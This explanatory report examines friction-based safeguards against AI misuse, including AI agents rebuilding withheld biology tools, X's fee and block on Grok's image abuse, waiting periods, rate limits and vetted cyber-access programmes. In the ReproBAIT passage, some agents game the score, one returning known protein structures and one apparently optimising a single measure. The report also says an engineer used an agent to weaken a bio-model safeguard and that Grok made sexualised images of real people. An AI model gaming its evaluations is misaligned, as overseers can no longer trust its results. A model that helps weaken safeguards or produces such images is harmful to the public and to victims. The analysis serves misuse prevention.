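Attackers in 2022 still had to find or build their own replacements. Coding agents might now do this for them, and AISI and SecureBio published a test of this in biology in October 2026. Scientists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers release only part of the information about a tool, either to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse. If an agent can fill in the rest, offering the tool only to vetted users doesn't stop other people from making their own copies.

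*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to rebuild selected functions of three tools. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused. Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet access. It received training data and either the abstract of the original paper or the whole paper, but never the code. Each agent made three attempts per tool with the abstract and three with the whole paper, for 72 attempts in all.

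The researchers expressed each result as a percentage of the original tool's score on one measure, so 100 means that the copy did as well as the original on that measure:

| Tool | Average with abstract only | Average with full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source tool for designing molecules | 100.9 | 99.8 | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 84.5 | 92.2 | $19.22 |
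| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

The closed-source tool tests omission most directly, because its developers described the method publicly but withheld the code. All 24 attempts to copy it scored at least 98.7, but the score measured only the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, and a valid molecule isn't necessarily useful. Muthupandiyan and colleagues say the test left little room to tell good copies from mediocre ones.

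ProteinMPNN was a harder test. The researchers ran its original training code under the same time limit, and the result reached 89 percent of the published tool's performance. Eleven of the agents' 24 attempts did at least as well. Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 percent when given the full paper. The researchers take this as a sign that it had optimised for the one measure rather than built a better tool.

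No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100, but it returned known protein structures instead of training a tool to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 60, and its structures almost entirely lacked a common feature of natural proteins. The time limit may explain part of the failure, since RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero after 12 hours.

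The full paper added only 7.7 points for ProteinMPNN and nothing for the closed tool. These results may understate the effect of publishing less, because the agents may have had information beyond what the researchers gave them. ProteinMPNN's code has been public since 2022, and an automated check found signs that agents had memorized details of it in 17 of 24 attempts. An agent with no prior information about a tool might depend much more on what the developer disclosed.

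The researchers also chose the tools, supplied the data and provided a way to measure progress, which an outsider would have to do without them. No novice took part. In a smaller comparison, with one attempt for each combination, Kimi K3 scored 71.9 on ProteinMPNN with the full paper and a simple agent program. It scored zero when the researchers ran it through Claude Code, probably because the model and the program did not work well together. A beginner who chose that combination might have concluded that the task was impossible.

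Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that a developer who keeps a tool's code private can still lose control over who can do what the tool does. They think it is unclear how developers should respond, but they want more research on controlling data. Their results show that managed access is weak when the method and the data are public and only the software is missing, not that it fails in general.

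### What a shorter delay is worth

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, makes the stronger claim that safeguards which assume "coding is hard" may work only for a limited time. One of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard in an open biological model over a weekend. They consider the immediate risk low because other public models already perform better, and they acknowledge that an AI engineer is not a complete novice.

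Accidental obstacles are also disappearing for good reasons. Small academic teams often write research software for a single paper and never maintain it, so it becomes fragile and hard to run. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to repair or speed up such software. Most of the human work shifted to checking whether the results were right, which may also be the part a novice finds hardest. Honest scientists gain a great deal from these improvements, and it would be hard to argue for keeping their tools broken.

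In the earlier example, with 1,000 people able to write a wrapper, the average wait for one to be published was about ten weeks. If agents raised the number of people to 10,000, and each was as likely as before to publish a wrapper, the wait would fall to about a week. Agents may also make a shared wrapper unnecessary, because each user can ask for a private one. Search engines and app stores would then have no shared wrapper to remove.

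The value of even a ten-week delay depends on the harm. Each week without an easy nudify tool spares some people from abuse, because an impulsive misuser may have lost interest by the time a tool appears. A motivated novice planning an attack can wait, so a delay then helps mainly if defenders use it to patch software or improve screening. Leaving out the interface is such a small burden on the provider that even a short delay can justify it, as long as nobody treats the delay as permanent and cancels a stronger safeguard because of it.

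Withholding data may protect against misuse for longer than withholding code. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion to collect. A coding agent can rewrite a program in an afternoon, but it cannot repeat those experiments. Withholding only works for data that nobody has released yet, and Righetti and colleagues are unsure how many harmful capabilities would need new data at all.

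Leaving out the easy interface also works differently for a model that stays on the provider's own computers. A wrapper around such a model still sends every request through the provider's API, so the provider can see the traffic, charge for it and close the account.

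## Prices, waiting periods and usage limits

A provider that hosts the model can also charge more for each use, make users wait, or cap how much one account can do. A price deters people who only half want the result, and a card payment leaves a record of who paid. A waiting period stops people who change their minds before it ends, and it disrupts scams that rely on hurrying the victim. A volume limit hinders people who need to do the same thing thousands of times.

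The way a provider charges can matter as much as the amount. With a flat subscription of $8 a month, someone who makes one picture pays $8 for it, while someone who makes 800 pays a cent each. A flat fee therefore discourages casual misusers more than heavy ones. In January 2026, the social network X put such a fee on an image editor that its users were abusing on a huge scale.

### Grok's image editor

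Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, has a public account on X that anyone can address. Newswav dates the feature that let users alter photos of real people to 29 December 2025. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a few words, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. That one public reply replaced four steps that Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) describe in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*: finding a suitable tool, supplying a picture of the victim, making the fake in private and posting it somewhere. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), plain requests were enough, without users having to get round any safeguard.

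Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, separately estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

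| Estimate by | Images covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 collected from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53 percent |
| Conger and colleagues | 4.4 million posted from 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 4.6 million made over 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65 percent, or 3 million |

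The totals differ partly because the Center counted more kinds of people and treated swimwear as sexualised. It's also impossible to tell from a picture alone whether the person in it agreed. The Center extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 in its sample. Even if it classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

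### What the fee achieved

On 9 January (8 January in parts of the United States), X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78 percent, though new subscribers would have made the fall smaller.

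That figure covers harmless pictures as well as abusive ones, and people making harmless ones also lost the tool. We can't tell from the data whether the fee turned away a larger share of abusers than of other users, so its selectivity could have been close to 1.

The restriction was also narrower than Grok's replies to non-subscribers suggested. Kotaku reports that people who paid nothing could still edit images elsewhere on X and on Grok's own website and app. Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* adds that pictures made without publicly prompting Grok stayed out of the public feed. An abuser who didn't pay could therefore still make the picture but had to post it separately, which was one of the four steps that Grok had removed. Restoring that step may have mattered a good deal to victims, since abusers often aim to humiliate them publicly.

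Anyone who only wanted the picture could get it for less on the nudify websites that ISD surveyed, where $8 usually buys between 16 and 80 images.

eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* points out that X holds subscribers' card details and could identify those who misused the tool. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* also sees an opportunity to track offenders, but objects that the fee turned harm into "a paid-for capability". Payment records deter only people who expect to be traced, however, and many of these users had been making their requests in public under their own accounts.

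### What the later block achieved

On 14 January X announced that it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Unlike the fee, these measures were designed to refuse such requests, and DW reports that they applied to paying subscribers too.

The share of Grok's pictures that depicted people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10 percent by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics. The fee could explain this only if subscribers had always behaved very differently from other users. If 10 percent of subscribers' pictures had been of this kind all along, and subscribers made 22 percent of the images, the share among everyone else must have been about 61 percent for the overall share to reach 50 percent. More likely, X began filtering requests shortly before it announced the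 block. On this reading, the fee mainly reduced how many pictures Grok made, and the block mainly changed what they depicted. With only five days between the two announcements, nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the fee and the block.

Conger and colleagues found that after the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block also didn't cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

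Fontana and colleagues analysed 50,041 public conversations on X in which Grok made an image between 19 February and 27 March, when both restrictions were in force. In 1,526 of them (3.05 percent), a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok complied. Excluding 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person depicted lowers the figure to 2.94 percent. These figures are not comparable with the 53 percent from December, because AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, whatever the user had asked for. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

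Their data give some idea of whom the fee failed to stop. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Of these, 170 had more than one case and accounted for 56 percent of the total, and the nine most active averaged about 34 cases each in the sample alone. A flat fee should deter frequent users like these least, because it comes to pennies per picture for them, though abuse may have been just as concentrated before the fee. Only 5.2 percent of the cases involved a change into swimwear, the only clothing X had named in its announcement, while 60.4 percent involved making clothes more revealing in some way. Users may have moved to requests that the block did not cover.

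Neither measure satisfied regulators. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, the day Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission. The Centre also says that X went further than the fee under pressure from European regulators.

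In October Ofcom's investigation reached the stage at which the regulator decides whether X broke the law. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Neither case has reached a decision.

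Lawmakers have moved from restricting such tools to banning them. Minnesota's ban took effect on 1 August, and xAI failed to block it in court (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). An EU ban has applied since 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. X already had to assess its services' risks every year, and none of its three reports assessed Grok.

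### Waiting out an impulse

X chose a fee, but a waiting period might have deterred many of the people who joined in on a whim. A wait works if misusers lose interest faster than honest users. Suppose the number of impulsive users who still want to act halves every six hours. After a 24-hour wait, one in sixteen would remain. If the number of motivated novices halves only every 60 days, the same wait would stop about one in a hundred of them.

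Handgun sales provide some of the best evidence that this happens outside arithmetic. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) analysed every change in American states' waiting-period laws since 1970. They estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17 percent, and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent depending on which other factors they controlled for. They again found fewer homicides when they studied a federal law that, from 1994, temporarily imposed a wait in only some states. That law also required background checks, which makes the effect of the wait harder to isolate.

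The study measured deaths, so it can't show how many buyers changed their minds. Most gun homicides happened despite the waiting periods, which do nothing about people who already own a gun. The result probably applies only partly to AI, because an angry buyer who has to wait for a handgun has few other ways to get one that evening, while someone who has to wait for one image editor can open another in seconds.

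Google is using a waiting period to protect Android phone owners from scammers who talk them into installing harmful apps. It is starting to require Android developers to verify their identity, including those who distribute apps outside Google's store. In March 2026, *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) announced an "advanced flow" for experienced users who still want to install apps from unverified developers.

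The owner first has to find and switch on a setting meant for developers. According to devtake, the phone then asks the owner to confirm that nobody is coaching them through the process on a call. The phone then restarts, which would end any call in progress, and the owner has to wait 24 hours. After that, the owner can allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely, but still sees a warning before each installation. 9to5Google says the wait is required only once, so an owner who chooses the indefinite option doesn't face it again.

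Android Developers, Google's site for app makers, says that scammers rely on "manufactured urgency" and that the delay gives people time to think. The wait should therefore hinder scammers more than legitimate users. A hobbyist waits one day, once, while a scammer has to keep the victim frightened overnight, when the victim might mention the call to a relative. The coaching question is a weaker safeguard, because a victim who trusts the caller will give whatever answer the caller suggests, but it may still alert a few people who didn't know that scammers coach their victims.

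The first version of the flow began reaching phones on 18 August, according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026). Google scheduled the identity requirement to start on 30 September in four countries. Installing apps from a connected computer with ADB, a tool for programmers, remains exempt. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many scams the wait has prevented, or how many scammers called again the next day.

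Independent developers object mainly to the identity requirement. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps, argued in 2025 that it could not make volunteer programmers register with Google and that the rule would end the project. Devtake describes the advanced flow as a concession to F-Droid and other critics. Google has also promised free accounts with limited distribution for students and hobbyists. The advanced flow keeps apps from unregistered developers available, but a curious newcomer now has to change a hidden setting, answer a question about scams and wait until the next day. As in Alexander's examples, people with little motivation are the most likely to give up, and here those people are a small developer's potential users.

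An AI provider could make new accounts wait before they can use agents or send large numbers of requests. The wait would stop some people who misuse AI on impulse, but a skilled criminal would open accounts in advance and lose very little.

### Limits on volume

WhatsApp has limited message forwarding since 2018, after rumours that spread on the service contributed to mob killings in India. In 2019 it cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five worldwide, a limit it had already set in India. WhatsApp reported that forwarding fell by about 25 percent. In April 2020 it restricted messages that had already passed through five or more forwards in a chain to one chat at a time, and reported a 70 percent fall in the number of such messages.

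Users could still repeat the action as often as they liked, so these limits added friction without banning it. The figures come from the company. They count forwarded messages of every kind, including jokes and prayers, and miss anything people passed on by other means. They are good evidence that a few extra taps change mass behaviour, but much weaker evidence that fewer people believed a dangerous rumour.

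A cut in forwarding can reduce a message's reach by a much larger percentage. If each person who gets a message passes it on to 1.2 others on average, a 25 percent cut lowers the average to 0.9 and the message dies out. If the average is two, the same cut lowers it to 1.5. The message keeps spreading, but in the tenth round it reaches about 58 new people for each person who started it, instead of 1,024. Melo, Vieira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated the forwarding limits for *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). The limits delayed messages considerably but could not stop highly viral ones from spreading through public groups.

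Rate limits, the caps AI providers set on each account's requests, do little to prevent a single harmful answer. Novices in the Active Site trial asked only about 23 questions a day, and a cap low enough to obstruct them would make a chatbot useless to a student. RAND's hacking agent cost less than $20 to run, so neither a modest price nor an ordinary cap would have stopped it. In AISI's tests, each advance took about ten times as much computing as the last, so a cap that cut an attacker's computing to a tenth would set the attacker back by only one advance.

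Prices and usage limits affect mass fraud more, because the fraudster earns very little from each attempt. Suppose one scam message in 10,000 brings in $500, an average of five cents per message. A fraudster whose account allows 1,000 messages a day would then earn $1,500 in a 30-day month. If the account costs $20 and the fraudster has no other expenses, the fraud loses money only when the cap is below 400 messages a month, or about 13 a day, which is less than many honest customers need.

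Fraudsters can also avoid rate limits by asking the model for one good template and sending it to a million people, which takes a single request. Rate limits therefore matter most for fraud in which the model has to do new work for each victim, by tailoring every message or keeping up a conversation for weeks. They can also slow an intruder whose agents are working through dozens of organisations, which would give defenders more time to notice.

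Raising the price of a replacement account helps more than lowering the cap. If a replacement account cost the fraudster in the example $600 in money and trouble instead of $20, a cap of 400 messages a day would make the fraud unprofitable, and few honest customers would reach that limit.

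## Identity checks and approved-user programmes

Identity checks also make it harder for banned users to replace their accounts, because they can open a new email account in a minute but few people have a second passport. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking developers to verify their organisation before using its most advanced models through the API. Verification required a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

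Suppose a provider takes five days on average to catch and ban a misuser. If he needs only a new email address to return, he can continue almost without a break. If he has to wait 90 days between verifications, he is active for five days in every 90, or about 6 percent of the time, and less if the provider never accepts a banned person's ID again. He could be active more often if he borrowed or stole someone else's documents.

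An identity check also links use of the system to someone the provider can name, whereas clicking through a warning gives the provider no new information about the user. The strength of that link depends on who has to show ID. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not individual users, so one employee's ID could cover a colleague whom OpenAI had never checked.

The largest difference between an identity check and friction that merely inconveniences users is that the check lets the provider loosen its filters for the people it admits. An ordinary filter has to treat a security professional and a criminal alike when they ask for the same thing. Vetted access lets the provider answer the professional while still refusing people it hasn't approved.

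Whether vetted access makes the world safer depends on the alternative. Suppose there are ten misusers, each of whom causes one unit of harm with the ordinary filters in place and five without them. Filtering everyone leads to 10 units of harm, filtering no one leads to 50, and a vetting programme that wrongly admits one of the ten leads to 14. Vetted access is therefore safer than releasing the full capability to everyone, but riskier than filtering everyone. The argument for accepting that risk is that honest defenders do valuable work with the extra freedom. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations AI tools for securing important software, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in partners' code by June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

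### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, shows in detail how vetting works. Customers can review code and patch known flaws without the programme, but they may need it when Claude blocks more sensitive work, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Applicants need a paid plan or a billing account, and they sign in to a portal as either an individual or an organisation. An individual has to show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one administrator applies for everybody. All applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude. What else they must show depends on which of three tiers they want:

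| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it allows | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, and building tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Evidence about the work | The applicant's description | Accreditation, certificates, published work or past reports | Proof of authority to test such systems |
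| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The checks for Defense Access mainly establish identity, since the main evidence of purpose is the applicant's own description. Those for Red Team Access come closer to verifying a profession. A company's in-house team must prove that the company has a security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It must also supply certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every Specialized Access application.

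Approval does not remove every safeguard. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all three tiers, and warns that its filters may still block some permitted work. The looser rules apply only to hacking, so a verified penetration tester who asks about dangerous biology is subject to the same filters as anyone else.

Anthropic generally keeps approved users' data to look for misuse, and people review some of the requests its automatic systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It also requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers, and does not yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. Otherwise, an approved company could build a product that gives unverified customers capabilities reserved for verified users.

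Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. This helps an honest researcher who sent the wrong document, but it also lets a patient applicant who intends misuse improve a false application.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. The company then added tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI introduced the current tiers, which are Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, whose members may also "go on offense", according to The Stack.

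An individual who wants Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, stronger account security and a hardware security key (a small physical device that confirms a login) before the identity check can begin. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check includes a government ID and the kind of "know your customer" checks that banks use. The hardware key makes an approved account harder to steal or lend, but it is not evidence of the user's intentions.

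OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organisations. They complete an intake form and, if OpenAI requests it, a business check by the verification company Persona. OpenAI then decides whether each organisation is suitable and which tier it may join.

How far OpenAI loosens its filters depends on the model as well as the user. OpenAI says Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, keeps standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. They need another approval to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber, and must send requests from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed in advance. A misuser who is mistakenly approved for Blue therefore doesn't get the full hacking capability of OpenAI's models.

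Google used vetting to stagger a release. On 30 September 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Argon, a model that it says can find, confirm and patch critical software flaws without human help. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google planned to give a version without cyber guardrails to its own teams and members of its Fairwind Program. Other customers would get Argon later, starting with paying API users and subscribers to Google's Ultra plan. Google said it was still adjusting the guardrails and could safely release capabilities at this level only in phases.

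Approved-user programmes check who users are and give approved users access before others. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calls this head start an "adaptation window", in which defenders can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get access first. The benefit depends on how quickly they make the repairs, and a small business that installs its updates a year late gains little.

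Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions of membership. Google investigates each applicant organisation's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how those employees use it, and may not share or resell it. They may use it for tasks such as simulating an authorised attack or taking malware apart to study it. When members use the unguarded version of Argon, contracts and employer supervision must prevent much of the misuse that a filter would otherwise block.

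Google had more than 650 Fairwind partners when it launched the programme on 2 September. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June, and the project's members are moving into the Specialized tier without reapplying for the current models. None of the three companies appears to have published how many applicants it refused, so outsiders can't calculate how selective any of these checks is. The standards are also partly private. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported that Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier restricted model. Google has since named its priority sectors and described its background checks, though only in general terms.

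### Does identity predict purpose?

Vetting assumes that people's identities and jobs help predict how they will use a model. This is plausible for outsiders. A novice determined to attack a hospital usually can't produce a testing accreditation, and would find it hard to invent a year-old company with clients and certified staff. Someone acting on impulse is unlikely even to start the application.

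Identity checks may be less effective against people who already work in the field. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. The attacker claimed to have collected legitimate "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters, among others, to apply for Defense Access. If the claim is true, this attacker had a record that a reviewer could easily have mistaken for proof of good character.

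The problem is more acute in biology. In the same report's section on biological misuse, Anthropic presents five case studies and counts about 35 research efforts of concern. Working scientists ran these efforts, and Anthropic could not establish what they intended. Checking their passports and employers would have confirmed that they were scientists but would not have revealed their intent.

These cases suggest that a check based on profession could have a selectivity close to 1 within biology. If it turned away 20 percent of honest scientists and 20 percent of dishonest ones because they lacked the right documents, it would stop some misuse, but no more effectively than turning away a fifth of all applicants at random. Selectivity could fall below 1 if the dishonest scientists held established posts and many of the honest ones were students. The cases don't show that scientists are often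 dangerous. So much of biology is dual-use that some or all of the researchers may have had good reasons for their work, and calculating a rate from the figure of 35 would require knowing how many scientists use Claude for similar research.

Permission is easier to verify for hacking than for virus research, because the target of a hack has an owner who can grant it. If a tester claims that a shop hired them, the provider could in principle ask the shop. Nobody owns a virus, so the nearest equivalent might be a university's safety committee or a funder, which could confirm that a project exists and that someone has reviewed it. Neither could guarantee what a scientist will do with the results.

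Even in hacking, providers rarely verify permission for each job. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that the right person authorises each test, and largely has to trust the answer. Its ban on requests with "stated malicious intent" catches only people who state that intent. Some of its other rules also consider who will benefit from the applicant's work. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

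Identity checks can still deter people even when they don't reveal what those people intend. A scientist who has given his real name and employer risks his career if the provider reports him, while an anonymous user risks only losing an account. The threat of being reported probably works best on people who have something to lose and expect the provider to notice misuse. It would do little to deter a state team using false identities, or a scientist whose requests look like ordinary research.

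A provider can also judge people by what they do after it admits them. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, meaning copying a model by training another on its answers, none of the misuse in Anthropic's threat report involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging but weak evidence about vetting, because Anthropic credits a series of additional safeguards on those models and can report only the misuse it discovered. The report also came out before the October revision, so it can't show how well the three new tiers work.

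### Who gets left out

The rules can exclude an honest user, such as the woman from the beginning who wants to find security holes in a shop's website. Suppose the shop did hire her, and she works alone. She could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as an individual, but penetration testing belongs to Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. If she registers a company, the route for small firms requires it to be at least a year old and to have at least two testers with recognised certificates. She might still qualify with a recent credit, in her firm's name, for finding a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. She would then need further approval, because the shop is a customer. Fairwind offers her even less, since Google vets organisations and takes applications through its cloud sales teams.

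A student learning the same trade may have no clients or certificates. The student could apply for Defense Access as an independent researcher, but would have to pay for a plan and might have little work to describe. OpenAI does not approve anyone under 18, and it requires a hardware key, which is another expense. Anthropic's rule about physical documents excludes people who have no passport, licence or identity card.

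Access also depends on country. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI says that it can't approve people in unsupported regions under its current rules. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risks that someone will divert the capabilities or that a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. The concern about governments is reasonable, because an honest company may have no choice but to comply. But judging applicants by country can also exclude a hospital's security team, regardless of what the team says about itself. The hospital's attackers, meanwhile, can use an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

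OpenAI acknowledges that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from a number of individual Blue accounts. It apologised and told the affected users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user says they had been approved for more than a month when the fault removed their access, and that they then got a message saying the account was ineligible or the identity could not be verified. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule such a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

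In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another OpenAI user reports having had access since mid-April through a work account that was not eligible for the newly required account security. At the support team's suggestion, the user opened a personal account and passed Persona's identity check, but was still refused. These complaints show that wrongful exclusion probably happens, but they can't show how common it is because people who get in without trouble seldom post about it.

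Anthropic and OpenAI both leave their ordinary models open to people they reject from their approved-user programmes, and Anthropic says these models are enough for everyday secure development. Anthropic also says it wants to get advanced capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", and that it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. OpenAI describes its programme as a way of "reducing unnecessary friction through more precise safeguards". That description is fair for the people it admits, because they avoid refusals that would otherwise slow their work. Honest testers who fail the check still face all of those refusals when doing the same work.

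Anthropic and OpenAI also subsidise access. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a fund of $35 million in Claude credits to help open-source developers fix flaws. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to seek subsidised access. These subsidies answer the objection that defenders can't afford the tools, but they don't help people without accepted documents. OpenAI also warns that expressing interest doesn't guarantee eligibility or model access.

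### What applicants give up

The privacy objection to identity checks applies to approved users as much as rejected ones. An applicant may have to submit an identity document and an image of their face, then let the provider keep a record of what they ask. That record is unusually sensitive for security workers because it can describe unfixed flaws. Someone who broke into the provider's systems could learn where those flaws are and who is working on them. Researchers who report flaws under a pseudonym, perhaps for fear that a company will sue, must reveal their identity at least to the provider.

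Anthropic says it needs to retain data to detect and limit misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without data retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Independent researchers, who have no company lawyers to negotiate for them, get neither option. Google says its governance standards protect customers' data, but it also requires employers to track their staff, so both Google and the employer monitor users.

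OpenAI doesn't explain its rejections, which makes the process worse for people it turns down, since they submit their documents and don't learn what was wrong. Withholding the reasons has some value as a safeguard, because a detailed explanation would also help a misuser correct a false application. Anthropic is more open and publishes lists of the evidence it accepts. The lists save honest applicants some guesswork but also show dishonest ones what they would need to forge. Evidence from independent registers is harder to forge, though, than a description of one's own work.

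Greater privacy also reduces safety. A provider that sees less of what approved users do has to rely more on the initial check, which is least effective at preventing misuse by people with genuine credentials.

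## How people get round friction

People who misuse AI systems get round friction in four general ways. They can steal a verified customer's access, which lets them avoid the identity check. They can also use a solution that a more skilled person has shared or sold, switch to another provider or model, or get an AI assistant to guide them past an obstacle in other software. Many combine several of these methods, as did an attacker who stole customer data from South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026.

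### Using someone else's solution

The attacker behind the South Korean bank breaches didn't have to build a hacking agent. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) links the campaign to ARTEX, a free program that connects to a language model and automates penetration testing. According to Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services. The breaches exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, as Smalley reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026).

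A free wrapper like this costs its users only what they pay for the model, and anyone who can install it can use it. The person who writes one may not intend any harm. ARTEX's developer said the aim was to help organisations test their own security, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). On 8 October the developer announced that there would be no more public versions, and the program's page has since disappeared from GitHub. New users now have to find a copy elsewhere, but people who already have one can keep using it.

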